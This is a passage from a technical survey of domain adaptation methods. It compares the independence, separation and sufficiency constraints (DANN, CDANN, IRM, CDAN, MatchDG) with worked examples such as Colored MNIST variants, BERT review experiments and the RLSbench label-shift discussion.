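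Johansson and colleagues give a version with two features, each between −1 and 1. The label is positive when the second feature is. The two features always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Each feature has the same distribution in both domains and predicts the source label perfectly, but the target error is 0 if the encoder keeps the second feature and 1 if it keeps the first. An ideal invariant representation therefore exists, but the data do not determine which feature it keeps. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) calls features like the first one "label-flipping features", because their correlation with the label changes sign between domains, and warns that methods that match overall distributions can learn them by accident.

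### A feature that passes the test within each class

In domain generalization, every training domain has labels, so training would rule out g. But the target domain is unseen, and *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) points out that conditional adversarial methods cannot always identify the predictor that holds in every domain. The example from Mahajan and colleagues shows how this can happen.

The stable feature x_c determines the label, which is positive when x_c is at least 0. The model's inputs are x₁ = x_c + α and x₂ = α, where α is a constant that differs between domains. All the distributions in the table are uniform.

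| | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x_c for positives | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| x_c for negatives | −2 to 0 | −3 to −1 | −2 to 0 |
| x₁ for positives | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| x₁ for negatives | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 0 |

If the encoder keeps x₁, separation holds exactly in the training domains, and a threshold at 1.5 classifies all the training data correctly. In the target domain, the same threshold correctly classifies every negative but only a quarter of the positives, so its accuracy with balanced classes is 62.5%.

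Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers x_c, which gives perfect accuracy in all three domains. But x_c violates separation. When the two training domains have equally many examples, x_c carries 0.5 bits of information about the domain within each class, so CDANN penalizes x_c but not x₁. DANN does the same if both domains are balanced.

Mahajan and colleagues conclude that separation is insufficient and that the stable features do not satisfy it. In this example, though, a coarser version of x_c does satisfy it. An encoder that outputs only whether x₁ − x₂ is at least 0 reproduces the label, which always satisfies separation. So CDANN allows a correct classifier, but its objective does not favor this encoder over one that keeps x₁.

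The example requires the distribution of x_c within each class to differ between the two training domains. Mahajan and colleagues prove that when this distribution is the same across domains and x_c fully determines the label, separation leads to a representation that gives no further information about the domain once x_c is known. The proof covers only the domains it compares, so it does not rule out a misleading feature that behaves identically in all the training domains and changes only in the target.

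### The slab data

Mahajan and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial data with two features:

- The linear feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for positives and between −1 and −0.1 for negatives. With probability p, a random value between −0.1 and 0.1 replaces it, whatever the class. The noise probability p is 0 in the first source, 0.1 in the second and 1 in the target, where the feature is useless.
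- The slab feature runs from −1 to 1 and falls into seven slabs of width 0.2, separated by gaps of 0.1. The slabs alternate between negative and positive. This relationship is the same in every domain, apart from a random 10% of examples for which it points to the wrong class.

A model that used only the slab feature would classify about 90% of the examples correctly in any domain. But networks tend to learn simple features first, and the linear feature needs only one threshold, while the slab feature needs six.

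The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs, with 1,000 examples per domain. MMD and CORAL match statistics of the feature distributions without a discriminator, and their conditional versions match them within each class.

| Method | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0 | 96.0 | 57.6 |
| DANN | 99.9 | 94.8 | 53.0 |
| CDANN | 99.9 | 96.0 | 55.9 |
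| MMD | 99.9 | 95.9 | 62.9 |
| Conditional MMD | 99.9 | 96.0 | 58.9 |
| CORAL | 99.9 | 96.0 | 63.1 |
| Conditional CORAL | 99.9 | 96.0 | 64.7 |
| Random pairs from the same class | 100.0 | 96.1 | 59.5 |
| Pairs from the same slab | 99.9 | 97.8 | 77.8 |

DANN and CDANN did slightly worse on the target than ordinary training, although ordinary training varied by several points between runs. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the networks learn the linear feature first and keep it because a small shift in its distribution is enough to satisfy separation.

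This can't be right for exact separation. The noisy values have the same distribution for both classes. Separation requires the encoder to give noisy positives the same distribution of Z as clean positives, and noisy negatives the same distribution as clean negatives. Clean positives and clean negatives then have the same distribution of Z, so no encoding of the linear feature alone can both satisfy separation and help with prediction. Independence is less strict. The linear feature is positive half the time in both sources, so DANN can keep its sign without violating independence.

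The more likely explanation for CDANN's failure is a weak penalty. Within each class, the sign of the linear feature carries only 0.025 bits about the source, but adding it to the slab feature lowers the classification loss by 0.36 bits. Dropping it therefore lowers CDANN's objective only when λ exceeds about 14. Mahajan and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 100, and validation on the source domains selected 0.01 for both DANN and CDANN. This validation works against relying on the slab feature alone, since a model that does so is only 90% accurate on the source domains. The experiment is therefore good evidence that CDANN fails when a developer tunes it on source data, but it provides little evidence about strict separation.

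### Objects within a class

Mahajan and colleagues trace the failure of whole-class matching to differences within a class. They describe the data with a causal graph that contains an "object" variable, such as one particular person or one handwritten seven:

- The object determines the stable features, and the stable features determine the label.
- The object and the domain together determine the other features, such as rotation or background.
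- The stable features and the other features together produce the input.

The graph also allows objects to be more common in some domains than in others, even within a class. Suppose the domains are two countries, and 80% of sevens have a crossbar in one and 20% in the other. The crossbar is a stable feature that helps distinguish a seven from a one, but among sevens it is also evidence of the country. To satisfy separation, the encoder must discard the crossbar or give some crossed sevens the same representation as uncrossed ones.

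The same thing happens in the example with x₁, where a positive from domain 1 with x_c = 2 and a positive from domain 2 with x_c = 1 both have x₁ = 3. Matching the whole class pairs every example with one whose stable feature differs by 1, but the two distributions the discriminator compares are identical.

In the graph, the stable features are independent of the domain once the object is known, although knowing the class is not enough. Mahajan and colleagues therefore require two inputs from different domains to have the same representation only if they show the same object. Their training loss is

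Σ L_d + λ Σ dist(Φ(x_j), Φ(x_k))

L_d is the classification loss in training domain d, Φ is the encoder, and the second sum is over pairs from different domains that share an object. This penalty applies to x₁, which differs by 1 between matched examples, but not to x₁ − x₂.

For this loss, Mahajan and colleagues prove that some λ gives the correct classifier with unlimited data, provided that the domain affects features with some randomness. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover domains that rotate every image by a fixed angle, since a network could memorize how to undo the training angles and fail at a new one. The same problem arises in their numerical example, where x₂ is only ever 1 or 2 in training. An encoder could subtract the right amount for those values and the wrong amount when x₂ is 0. They conjecture that limits on model size usually prevent such failures.

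### Guessing which examples match

On the slab data, the method had access to which slab each training example belonged to, and target accuracy rose to 77.8%. But its 99.9% accuracy on the first source is higher than the slab feature alone allows, so the network was still using the linear feature.

Most datasets do not record which object each example comes from, so Mahajan and colleagues' method for this case, MatchDG, estimates which examples to pair. In the first of two phases, it pairs examples at random across domains within each class, and trains an encoder to bring paired examples together and push different classes apart. Every few passes through the data, it replaces each example's partner with the nearest example of the same class in the new representation. In the second phase, it trains a new network on the classification loss and the matching penalty, using the pairs from the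 first phase.

MatchDG assumes that two data points of the same class always have more similar stable features than two data points of different classes. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that the constructed example with x₁ violates this assumption, but they describe a variant that satisfies it and on which separation still fails.

They tested the method on rotated digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with 0 and 90 degrees as the target angles. Each original image appears at every training angle, so the true pairs are known. The table gives target accuracy in percent.

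| Images | Training angles | Ordinary training | Random pairs | MatchDG | True pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 | 93.0 | 93.4 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| Digits | 30, 45, 60 | 76.2 | 78.3 | 83.6 | 89.7 |
| Digits | 30, 45 | 59.7 | 63.8 | 69.7 | 80.4 |
| Clothing | 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 | 77.9 | 77.0 | 80.9 | 81.6 |
| Clothing | 30, 45, 60 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 43.8 | 54.0 |
| Clothing | 30, 45 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 33.0 | 41.8 |

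MatchDG did better than random pairs in every row, and the true pairs did better still. With all five angles, MatchDG found the true partner for 29% of the digits and 18% of the clothing. When Mahajan and colleagues mixed true and random pairs in fixed proportions, accuracy rose steadily with the share of true pairs. On digits, it rose from 93.4% with no true pairs to 96.0% with only true pairs.

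MatchDG's advantage is smaller or absent in other tests. On a version of the rotated digits with all 70,000 images at each of six angles, MatchDG averaged 97.6%, compared with 98.0% for both ordinary training and CDANN. On PACS, with a ResNet-18 network, MatchDG raised average accuracy from 81.7% to 83.2%. A hybrid version, which also pairs each image with an altered copy of itself, reached 84.4%.

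The hardest test used chest X-rays from three collections. Mahajan and colleagues shifted every image without pneumonia downwards in the training domains, so that the position of the lungs predicted the label. They left the target images unshifted.

| Target | Ordinary training | MatchDG | Hybrid | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA | 55.1 | 58.2 | 64.3 | 73.8 |
| CheXpert | 60.9 | 59.0 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
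| NIH | 53.4 | 53.2 | 57.6 | 59.9 |

MatchDG alone helped on only one target. The hybrid helped on two, probably because it paired images with randomly cropped copies, in which the lungs sit in a different place. If so, the gain came from someone knowing which changes to ignore. Altered copies depend on that knowledge, and *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) shows that they may fail to produce the intended invariance when the procedure that makes them has to guess the context. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) needs neither multiple domains nor a matching function. It trains a subnetwork to extract the misleading features and matches examples according to the subnetwork's predictions, so it depends on whether the subnetwork has actually learned those features.

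### What imperfect pairs remove

A wrong pair can do more than waste data. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, study pairs that are few and noisy, using a linear classifier on fixed features from a pretrained network. If δ_j is the difference between the features of the two examples in pair j, and w the classifier's weights, a penalty of the same kind as MatchDG's is

(λ/k) Σ (w·δ_j)², over the k pairs

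This penalty discourages the classifier from using any direction in which paired examples differ. If the examples also differ in a feature that predicts the label, such as the crossbar on a seven, the penalty suppresses that feature too.

GRIT instead finds the few directions in which the pairs differ most, removes them from the features completely, and leaves the rest unchanged. This works if the pairs differ more in the misleading directions than in the useful ones. Bai and colleagues combined GRIT with eight training methods on two image datasets, and it improved average accuracy on shifted data in all sixteen settings. In fifteen of them, it also did better than the penalty did with the same pairs.

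The pairs must also cover every kind of variation the model should ignore. Thousands of pairs that differ only in background provide no information about a second misleading cue. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are misleading, Bai and colleagues found that combining pairs for the two cues gave higher worst-group accuracy than using either type alone.

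## Three versions of Colored MNIST

Most datasets contain no matched pairs, so a developer who wants invariance usually has to impose it on whole distributions, as DANN and CDANN do. Which distributions should match depends on how the data were generated. Federici and colleagues showed this with three sets of colored digits in which color predicts the label during training but misleads the classifier in the test domain. The training domains also differ in digit frequencies in one set, in class frequencies in another, and in neither in the remaining set. Separation removes the color and keeps the digit on two of the sets but fails on the other.

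### Three constraints and one identity

The comparison involves three constraints on the representation Z:

- Independence: P(Z|E) = P(Z), so I(E;Z) = 0. DANN approximates this constraint.
- Separation: P(Z|Y,E) = P(Z|Y), so I(E;Z|Y) = 0. CDANN approximates this constraint.
- Sufficiency: P(Y|Z,E) = P(Y|Z), so I(E;Y|Z) = 0. One classifier on Z then gives the right probabilities in every domain.

(Researchers who study fairness know independence as demographic parity and separation as equalized odds.)

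The chain rule splits the information that Z and Y together carry about the domain in two ways:

I(E; Z,Y) = I(E;Y) + I(E;Z|Y) = I(E;Z) + I(E;Y|Z)

This gives an identity that links the three penalties:

I(E;Z|Y) + I(E;Y) = I(E;Y|Z) + I(E;Z)

If the class frequencies match across domains, I(E;Y) is zero. Separation then holds exactly when independence and sufficiency both hold, because two non-negative terms sum to zero only if both are zero.

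The left side is at least I(E;Y), which is positive when the class frequencies differ, so independence and sufficiency cannot both hold in that case. For the pneumonia label at Mount Sinai and the NIH, I(E;Y) is 0.16 bits, so the violations of the two constraints must add up to at least that much for any encoder. A stronger penalty on one violation increases the other.

Sufficiency has its own training method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. Its usual form minimizes

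Σ L_e + λ Σ ‖∇_w L_e‖², over the training domains e

where L_e is the classification loss in domain e and w the classifier's weights. The gradient ∇_w L_e is zero when no small change to the classifier would lower the loss in that domain. IRM needs no discriminator.

### How the sets differ

The original Colored MNIST comes from the paper that introduced IRM. The label is 1 with probability 0.75 for digits 5 to 9 and 0.25 for digits 0 to 4. Each image is red or green, and each label has its own matching color. The color matches the label in 90% of images in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

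Federici and colleagues added two variants. In the digit-shift set (d-CMNIST), the domain changes how common the high digits are, and the digit determines the probability of the label as before. In the class-shift set (y-CMNIST), the domain changes how common the labels are, and the label determines the probability of a high digit. The color matches the label at the same rates in all three sets.

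| Set | Share of images | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | High digits | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Original | Label 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Digit-shift | High digits | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Digit-shift | Label 1 | 45% | 65% | 50% |
| Class-shift | High digits | 45% | 65% | 50% |
| Class-shift | Label 1 | 40% | 80% | 50% |

The two variants are the same except that the digit and the label swap roles. In both, domain 1 supplies three quarters of the training images, so the digits and the labels are balanced over the training data as a whole. All three versions have the same test domain.

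Because only digit and color matter here, Federici and colleagues could optimize each constraint directly, without a neural network or a discriminator. They used a table of the probabilities that each of the 20 combinations of digit and color would be assigned to each of 64 values of Z, and the optimization adjusted those probabilities. They then trained DANN, CDANN and IRM on the images and compared the results.

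They measured performance by cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. In bits, a model that ignores the image and gives both labels a probability of 50% scores 1, and lower is better. The test cross-entropy has three parts, all computed on the test domain:

H(Y|X) + I(X;Y|Z) + KL(P(Y|Z) ‖ q(Y|Z))

H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect model, here 0.40 bits. I(X;Y|Z), the information loss, is what the encoder discarded about the label. The KL term is the remaining error, which arises because the classifier q learned a relationship between Z and Y that doesn't hold in the test domain.

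### What each strict constraint achieves

Federici and colleagues plotted their results as curves. The values below, in bits, follow from the probabilities above if the encoder satisfies each constraint exactly and otherwise keeps as much information about the training labels as possible.

| Set | Constraint | Z keeps | Training | Test | Information loss | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
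| Original | None | Digit and color | 0.51 | 1.99 | 0 | 1.59 |
| Original | Independence | Color | 0.61 | 2.49 | 0.07 | 2.02 |
| Original | Separation | Digit | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Original | Sufficiency | Digit | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Digit-shift | None | Digit and color | 0.46 | 2.20 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Digit-shift | Independence | A noisy mixture | 0.77 | 2.21 | 0.07 | 1.74 |
| Digit-shift | Separation | A noisy mixture | 0.79 | 1.65 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
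| Digit-shift | Sufficiency | Digit | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Class-shift | None | Digit and color | 0.46 | 2.20 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Class-shift | Independence | Almost nothing | 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Class-shift | Separation | Digit | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Class-shift | Sufficiency | Impossible | – | – | – | – |

On the original set, requiring independence gives a worse test result than using no constraint. Color matches the label more often in one training domain than in the other, but the labels are balanced, so each color appears on half the images in both domains. Color alone therefore carries no information about the domain, and neither does the digit alone. The two together do, because they indicate the same label in 70% of images in one domain and 65% in the other, so the encoder has to drop one of them. Color predicts 85% of the training labels correctly and the digit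 75%, so the classification loss favors keeping color, which predicts only 10% of test labels correctly.

Separation penalizes color on this set. Among images with label 1, 90% have the matching color in one domain and 80% in the other, so color carries 0.014 bits of information about the domain. High digits make up 75% of these images in both domains, so the encoder can keep the digit. The class frequencies are the same in both domains, so by the identity any representation that satisfies separation also satisfies sufficiency.

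*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the digit shapes and the labels have the same frequencies in every domain of the original set, and warns that conditional matching will fail if the digit frequencies change. In the digit-shift set, which tests this case, the digit carries 0.091 bits of information about the domain, and 0.069 bits once the label is known, so it violates both independence and separation.

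But neither constraint forces the encoder to discard everything. An encoder can satisfy separation by adding randomness until the domain information in the color and the digit cancels out. The best such Z takes two values. It copies the color for high digits and depends on it only weakly for low digits. In both training domains, one value appears on 78% of images with label 1 and 25% of images with label 0. This Z predicts the training labels slightly better than the digit does, but it relies on color, and its test cross-entropy of 1.65 bits is worse than that of a model that ignores the image.

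Sufficiency solves the digit-shift set because a high digit means a 75% chance of label 1 in every domain. No representation satisfies sufficiency on the class-shift set. A high digit there means a 67% chance of label 1 in training domain 1 and a 92% chance in domain 2, and the change in class frequencies affects every other feature too. Sufficiency is violated by 0.091 bits for a constant Z, 0.069 for the digit, 0.064 for color and 0.054 for both together. A stronger penalty therefore favors keeping both color and digit over the other three options.

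Requiring independence is even worse for preserving information about the label there. The H(Y|E) limit is 0.91 bits, but the best independent Z retains only 0.015 bits.

### When the constraints carry over to the test domain

Federici and colleagues prove when a constraint limits the change in P(Y|Z) between training and test data. Let T record whether an example belongs to the training or the test data. If T depends only on the domain, then

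I(Y;T|Z) ≤ I(Y;E|Z)

so sufficiency over all the domains guarantees that the classifier carries over. If T can also depend on the label, then

I(Y;T|Z) ≤ I(Y;T) + I(E;Z|Y)

Separation makes the last term zero but leaves I(Y;T), which measures the change in class frequencies between the training and test data. I(Y;T) is also zero on the class-shift set, because half the labels are 1 in both the pooled training data and the test domain. If 80% of the test labels were 1, the same classifier would still score 0.81 bits, while the best classifier on the same Z would score 0.60. Rescaling the probabilities by the class frequencies, as Lemberger and Panico do, would remove that difference.

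Both guarantees assume that a constraint that holds in the training domains also holds in the test domain. In an example from Federici and colleagues, the training pictures from every location show all cows on grass and all camels on sand. The background then satisfies sufficiency and separation in training as well as the animal does, so no penalty weight can make the model discard the background.

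### What the trained networks achieved

Federici and colleagues compared only the networks' total cross-entropies with the ideal curves, because the split into information loss and remaining error cannot be computed exactly for images. They trained each network for 3,000 steps without a penalty, then raised λ steadily over another 22,000 steps. For DANN, CDANN and IRM, λ reached about 440.

On the original set, DANN, CDANN and IRM all stayed close to the ideal curves for their constraints. CDANN and IRM lowered the test cross-entropy, while DANN approached a constraint that doesn't remove the color. DANN and CDANN also stayed close to their ideal curves on the digit-shift set, where following those curves leads to poor test results. Under a strong penalty, neither did better than a method that limits the total information in Z and doesn't use the domain labels.

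Federici and colleagues give two possible reasons why IRM ended far from the sufficiency optimum on the digit-shift set. First, IRM's penalty is weaker than sufficiency, since the gradients can be zero for a representation that violates sufficiency. Second, the gradients shrank quickly as λ rose, which may have left too weak a signal to change the encoder. Larger batches reduced the noise in the penalty but did not increase its size.

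IRM's accuracy also depends on how the developer chooses its settings. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, tested it on the original type of data, where a classifier that used only the digit would be 75% accurate. When they chose the settings by accuracy on the training domains, IRM and ordinary training both reached 10.0% in the domain with reversed colors, the accuracy of a classifier that follows the color. When they chose the settings with labelled target data, IRM reached 51.0% and ordinary training 26.5%. Validation on the training domains favors classifiers that use color because color predicts the labels there better than the digit does.

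CDANN did not reach its own optimum on the class-shift set, even though separation is the right constraint there. Federici and colleagues attribute this to unstable adversarial training. The penalty equals I(E;Z|Y) only if the discriminator is optimal, so they trained the discriminator for 64 steps per encoder step. Fewer steps gave worse and less stable results, especially on the two variants. More steps help but increase training time proportionally.

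The discriminator probably matters so much because the color signal is so small. Once the label is known, color provides only 0.010 bits of information about the domain, while dropping color raises the training loss by 0.35 bits, so an ideal CDANN drops color only when λ exceeds about 36. At that weight, an error of 0.01 bits in the discriminator's loss changes the objective as much as color does. The discriminator must also learn the uneven class frequencies, which carry nine times as much information about the domain, before it can isolate what color adds.

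### A stable cause that CDANN removes

The digit-shift problem does not depend on color. Suppose S is a risk factor for disease Y, and two hospitals differ only in how many of their patients have S.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| P(S=1) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| P(Y=1 given S=1) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| P(Y=1 given S=0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| P(Y=1) | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| P(S=1 given Y=1) | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| P(S=1 given Y=0) | 0.25 | 0.57 |

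This is covariate shift, and ordinary training handles it well. At both hospitals, a classifier that uses S is wrong for 25% of patients but predicts the correct probabilities, so S satisfies sufficiency.

But S does not satisfy separation. By Bayes' rule, a risk factor that is more common at B is also more common among B's sick patients and among its healthy ones. If a sick patient has the risk factor, that is slight evidence that the patient comes from B. CDANN penalizes this evidence, even though the effect of S on Y never changes.

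With equally many patients from each hospital, the identity becomes

0.056 + 0.017 = 0 + 0.073

in bits. CDANN's penalty for keeping S is 0.056 and DANN's is 0.073. The difference is I(E;Y), the information that the disease itself carries about the hospital. For any feature that satisfies sufficiency, conditioning on the class lowers the penalty by exactly this amount, so CDANN treats such a feature somewhat better than DANN but still penalizes it.

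If S is the only input, no random encoding of it can both satisfy separation and remain useful, so the encoder must discard S entirely. The best remaining classifier labels every patient sick, which is wrong for 50% of patients at A and 35% at B. At a finite λ, S lowers the classification loss by 0.172 bits, so CDANN keeps it until λ exceeds about 3.1, while DANN discards it at about 2.4.

The stable features in the causal graph of Mahajan and colleagues can violate separation in the same way, depending on the frequencies. On the original Colored MNIST, the digit satisfies both constraints because the domain changes neither the digits nor the labels.

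Zhang and colleagues identify causal assumptions under which matching is reasonable. If the domain doesn't change the distribution of the core factors, features that depend only on those factors satisfy independence. If the label causes the core factors and the domain changes only the label frequencies, such features satisfy separation. The digit-shift set meets neither assumption. The original set meets the assumption for DANN, but DANN's constraint still allows the encoder to keep color. The result doesn't rule out bad features that also satisfy the constraint.

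### When the causal direction calls for conditioning

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from an attribute A that should not influence the prediction, such as the sentiment of a product review when the task is to predict how helpful readers find it. Let X(a) be the text as it would have been if the attribute had the value a and all else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

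f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)), for all values a and a′

Nobody observes both versions of a real review, so no test on ordinary data can check this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues derive what the condition implies about observed data. The implications depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, and on what links the label to the attribute. The link can be confounding, where a hidden factor influences both, or selection, where both affect which examples enter the dataset.

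| How the data arise | Where f(X) must be independent of A |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | Within each class |
| The text causes the label, with confounding but no selection | Overall |
| The text causes the label, with selection but no confounding | Within each class |

The last row also requires the association to be "purely spurious", meaning that once A is known, the part of the text that A does not affect fully predicts the label.

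The rule follows from how A relates to the only part of the text that an invariant predictor can use. If the label causes the text, this part is related to A only through the label. When positive labels are more common among reviews with one value of A, this part is therefore correlated with A across the dataset, but not within each class. Requiring predictions to be independent of A would force the predictor to remove this correlation, even though it comes from the label.

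If the text causes the label, the same part of the text and the hidden factor are separate causes of the label, independent overall but related once the label is known. Suppose good writing and a popular type of product both increase a review's helpful votes. Among reviews with many votes, those of unpopular products tend to be better written. A penalty within each class would therefore discourage a predictor from detecting good writing.

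Selection can create this kind of relationship in the data, as when a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Conditioning is therefore needed in the last row, even though the text causes the label.

The attribute A is not a domain label. Veitch and colleagues stress that all values of A occur within a single training domain, and call it essentially a coincidence that the same conditions appear in domain adaptation. In their example, A could be a review's score and E the website that published the review, and a predictor has no reason to ignore everything that differs between websites.

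*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) derives a rule for domain labels that chooses a constraint based on the causal structure of the data. The rule assigns separation to data where the label causes the features, independence to one structure with confounding, and sufficiency to another. An invariant representation satisfies the assigned constraint, but a representation can satisfy it without being invariant. If the developer assumes the wrong structure, an invariant representation may not satisfy the constraint either.

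### Tests on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested the rule with BERT, a pretrained language model. They penalized the model when the distribution of its predictions differed between values of A, and they measured the difference by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). One version of the penalty compares all examples, as DANN does, and the other compares examples within each class, as CDANN does.

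In one experiment, researchers added an artificial attribute to Amazon clothing reviews by attaching one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the". The label was whether the review gave a high or a low score. Here the label causes the text, because people write reviews to explain their scores. The suffix agreed with the label in 30% of the training reviews, so it was informative. They then swapped the suffixes and counted how often the predicted label changed. The best model with the within-class penalty changed 1.4% of its predictions, compared with 2.8% for the best model with the overall penalty. A strong overall penalty could also produce stable predictions, but accuracy was then very low.

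Two further tasks used real review text, with the score as a stand-in for sentiment:

- Predicting whether readers found a review helpful. The text causes the label, and the researchers created confounding by setting a different threshold of votes for positive and negative reviews.
- Predicting whether the product had the category tag "Clothing". The product determines the text, and the researchers created the association by selecting reviews.

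In both tasks, label and sentiment agreed in 30% of the training examples, and this share varied across the test sets. The labels were balanced throughout. Models trained without a penalty lost accuracy as the association reversed, and on the helpfulness task they did worse than chance when the share reached 80%. The most robust models used the overall penalty for helpfulness and the within-class penalty for product category. The robust models were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data because they no longer used the association.

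The overall penalty was the wrong one for the category models. It lowered their accuracy and also made them more sensitive than models without any penalty to replacing positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa.

The third dataset, MNLI, contains pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. It needed no artificial association, because contradictions contain words such as "not" unusually often and models learn to rely on these words. Annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, so the label causes the text. The within-class penalty substantially improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, with only a small loss in overall accuracy, while the overall penalty brought no improvement. When the within-class penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer to every pair, and accuracy on the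 worst combination fell to zero.

These experiments support the causal rule better than comparisons between unrelated datasets would, because the reviews, the model and the type of penalty stayed the same while the causal direction changed. But their design also favors the rule, since the researchers created the associations in the review tasks and kept the labels balanced. The theorem about performance in new domains likewise assumes that P(Y) does not change.

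### When nobody knows the causal graph

Even the correct constraint can remove useful information. Veitch and colleagues give an example with a single feature that is 1 only when the label and the attribute are both 1. When the feature is 1, the label is also 1 in every domain. But changing the attribute can change the feature, so a counterfactually invariant predictor must ignore the feature.

In their graphs, the researchers also assume that the part of the text A does not affect is connected to A only through the routes described above. If the two share another common cause, the penalty removes more than it needs to. The researchers add that the rule is hard to apply to more complicated tasks, such as question answering.

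In MNLI, the annotators' instructions establish the causal direction. Without similar documentation, a developer may be unable to infer the direction from the data. The original Colored MNIST is consistent with both directions, because its images and labels would be exactly the same whether the digit determined the probability of the label or the label determined the probability of the digit. The two directions have different consequences only when the frequencies of digits and labels change. Suppose high digits rise from 50% to 65% of the images in a new domain. If the digit causes the label, a high digit still has a 75% chance of label 1. If the label causes the digit, label 1 must have risen to 80% of the images, and a high digit now has a 92% chance of label 1.

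## RLSbench: adapting without target labels when class frequencies change

Separation was the right constraint for the class-shift digits, and CDANN could approximate it because both training domains had labels. In unsupervised adaptation, the target has no labels, so a method that conditions on the class must estimate it. It usually uses the classifier's own prediction, as in the conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN) of Long and colleagues.

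*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of adaptation methods under changing class frequencies, calls CDAN "CDANN". Here, CDANN always means the method of Li and colleagues, which uses true classes, and CDAN means the method that uses predictions. The difference between them matters most when class frequencies change.

### A discriminator that receives the prediction

CDAN has an encoder, a classifier and one discriminator, like DANN. But its discriminator receives the outer product of the features z and the predicted class probabilities g:

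z ⊗ g = (g₁z, g₂z, …, g_K z)

The discriminator receives K copies of the feature vector, one per class, each multiplied by the predicted probability of that class. If the classifier is certain that an image shows a seven, the copy for "seven" contains the features and the other nine copies contain only zeros. The discriminator can then apply one set of weights to sevens and another to ones.

A simpler design would append g to z, but Long and colleagues tried this without success. The average of the appended vectors gives only the mean features and the mean prediction. It misses the class-specific information in the average outer product, which has a separate block of mean features for each class, scaled by how often the classifier predicts that class.

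When the outer product would have more than 4,096 numbers, which happens with more than 132 features on the 31 Office classes, Long and colleagues use a shorter random approximation. They multiply z and g by fixed random matrices, then multiply the two results element by element.

Uncertain predictions are a risk, so a variant of CDAN weights each image in the domain loss by

1 + exp(−H(g))

where H(g) is the entropy of the prediction, computed with natural logarithms. The weight is 2 for a certain prediction and 1.03 for one spread evenly over 31 classes, so the least certain images count about half as much as the most certain. In the experiments, exp(−H(g)) was close to 1 for correct predictions and much lower for wrong ones. A confident error still gets nearly full weight.

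The table gives average target accuracy in percent with ResNet-50. ImageCLEF-DA is a collection of twelve object classes from three photo datasets.

| Images | Source only | DANN | CDAN | CDAN with entropy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 76.1 | 82.2 | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| Office-Home | 46.1 | 57.6 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| ImageCLEF-DA | 80.7 | 85.0 | 87.1 | 87.7 |

CDAN improved on DANN in all three collections, and later methods such as *IDAL* (2025) build on its discriminator. But these results provide little evidence about label shift, because the classes in ImageCLEF-DA are exactly balanced and those in the two Office collections are fairly balanced.

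### Why a predicted class is not a substitute for the true one

Let Ŷ stand for the prediction that CDAN's discriminator receives along with Z. The lowest loss the discriminator can reach is

min L_d = H(E|Z,Ŷ) = H(E|Z) = H(E) − I(E;Z)

The second equality holds because the classifier computes Ŷ from Z, so Ŷ adds no information beyond Z. With an optimal discriminator, CDAN's penalty therefore equals DANN's. The outer product only makes differences within a class easier for an imperfect discriminator to find.

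The chain rule shows what changes when predictions replace labels:

- With predictions, the penalty is I(E;Ŷ) + I(E;Z|Ŷ).
- With true labels, it is I(E;Y) + I(E;Z|Y).

The data fix I(E;Y), so the encoder can reduce only the second term when the true labels are used, but it can reduce both terms when predictions replace them. Reducing I(E;Ŷ) makes each class's frequency more similar between the source and target predictions, even if the true frequencies differ.

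CDAN's penalty is therefore the same as DANN's in the two-digit example, where 90% of the source digits are zeros and 90% of the target digits are ones. The penalty is 0.531 bits for a representation that identifies every digit and zero for the three-valued code. Strict CDAN favors the code, even though the source-trained classifier mislabels 80% of the target images when it uses the code.

Wrong predictions can align one class with another even when class frequencies match. Suppose sevens and ones are equally common in both domains, and the classifier labels all the target ones correctly but labels 40% of the target sevens "one". In the copy of the features for "one", the discriminator compares source ones with a target group that is 29% sevens. Those sevens are easy to recognize as target images, so the encoder receives a gradient that moves them towards the source ones. As they move, the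 classifier becomes more confident in the error, and their entropy weight rises.

One term in the penalty, I(E;Ŷ), counteracts this. The classifier now predicts "one" more often in the target than in the source, which raises the term, and moving some images back lowers it. This correction depends on class frequencies being the same in both domains. If sevens are more common in the target, labelling the extra sevens as something else also lowers the term.

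### Generalized label shift

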